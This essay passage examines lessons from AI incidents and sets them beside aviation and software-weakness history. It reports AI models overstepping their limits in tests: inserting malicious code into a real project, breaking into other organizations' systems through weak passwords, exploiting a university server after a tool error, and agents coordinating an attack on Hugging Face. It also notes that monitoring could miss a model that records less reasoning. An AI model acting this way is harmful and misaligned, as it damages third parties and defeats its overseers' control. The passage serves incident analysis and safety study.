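AI investigators can rerun the same moment of an incident, which crash investigators can't do. During a British government test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic later restarted the episode from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the reruns, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The rerun rate is a measured version of the nuclear analysts' conditional probability, though it depends on the starting point, and the usual safeguards were off. The large difference between models suggests that a finding about one model's behavior may not apply to the next.

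Weaknesses in the surrounding software last much longer. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, has been publicly known since 1998 and was still third in MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Fifteen types of weakness appeared in every MITRE top-25 list from 2019 to 2023. At Microsoft, memory-handling errors accounted for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities fixed each year from 2006 to 2018, even though the company replaced much of its software in that time.

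Broad categories of weakness persist partly because they cover so many cases, and partly because researchers keep finding the weaknesses they know how to look for. But the categories are still useful for choosing countermeasures. Google began writing new Android code in programming languages that prevent most memory errors, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024.

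Faulty test environments also recurred at different AI companies in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own past test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and that the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points rather than newly discovered flaws. Matias and Zhang note that developers at other firms found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Developers knew what to search for because of the first incident, and their searches gave them a larger sample.

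Not every escape involved a misconfiguration. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the British testers deliberately allowed internet access and found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs.

Tasks that models couldn't complete as intended may be a more general cause. The Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications had first failed to open a practice form. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes another Anthropic model that got an error from a university's online analysis tool, then found a flaw in the website and ran its calculation on the university's server. Together with OpenAI's impossible tasks, these cases form a pattern across two companies and several models. But Anthropic's cases have no comparison group, and models probably encounter broken tools very often and usually just report the error. The pattern is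 therefore a good reason for developers to check their tests for broken tasks, but it doesn't show how much harm this would prevent.

### Causes that earlier incidents could not show

The argument against relying on past incidents is that when AI systems gain new abilities, incidents have new causes. OpenAI calls the July breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. An investigator studying the chatbots of 2023 could not have discovered that hundreds of agents would divide up an attack, because those models couldn't work for days or coordinate on that scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

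Aviation has had the same problem. The Comet, the first jet airliner, flew higher than its predecessors and needed much higher cabin pressure. Two Comets broke up in 1954 after repeated pressurization had cracked their fuselages. Engineers had learned a lot about engines and weather from decades of investigating slower aircraft, but this had not prepared them for this kind of failure.

New abilities can also make an old weakness dangerous. A shared service or an exposed password in a test environment may cause no harm for years, until a model can exploit it. Developers should therefore fix the weaknesses an incident reveals, whichever model exploited them.

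OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is a useful check against a past attack, but the monitoring relies partly on agents writing down what they intend to do. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the same monitoring might miss a similar attack.
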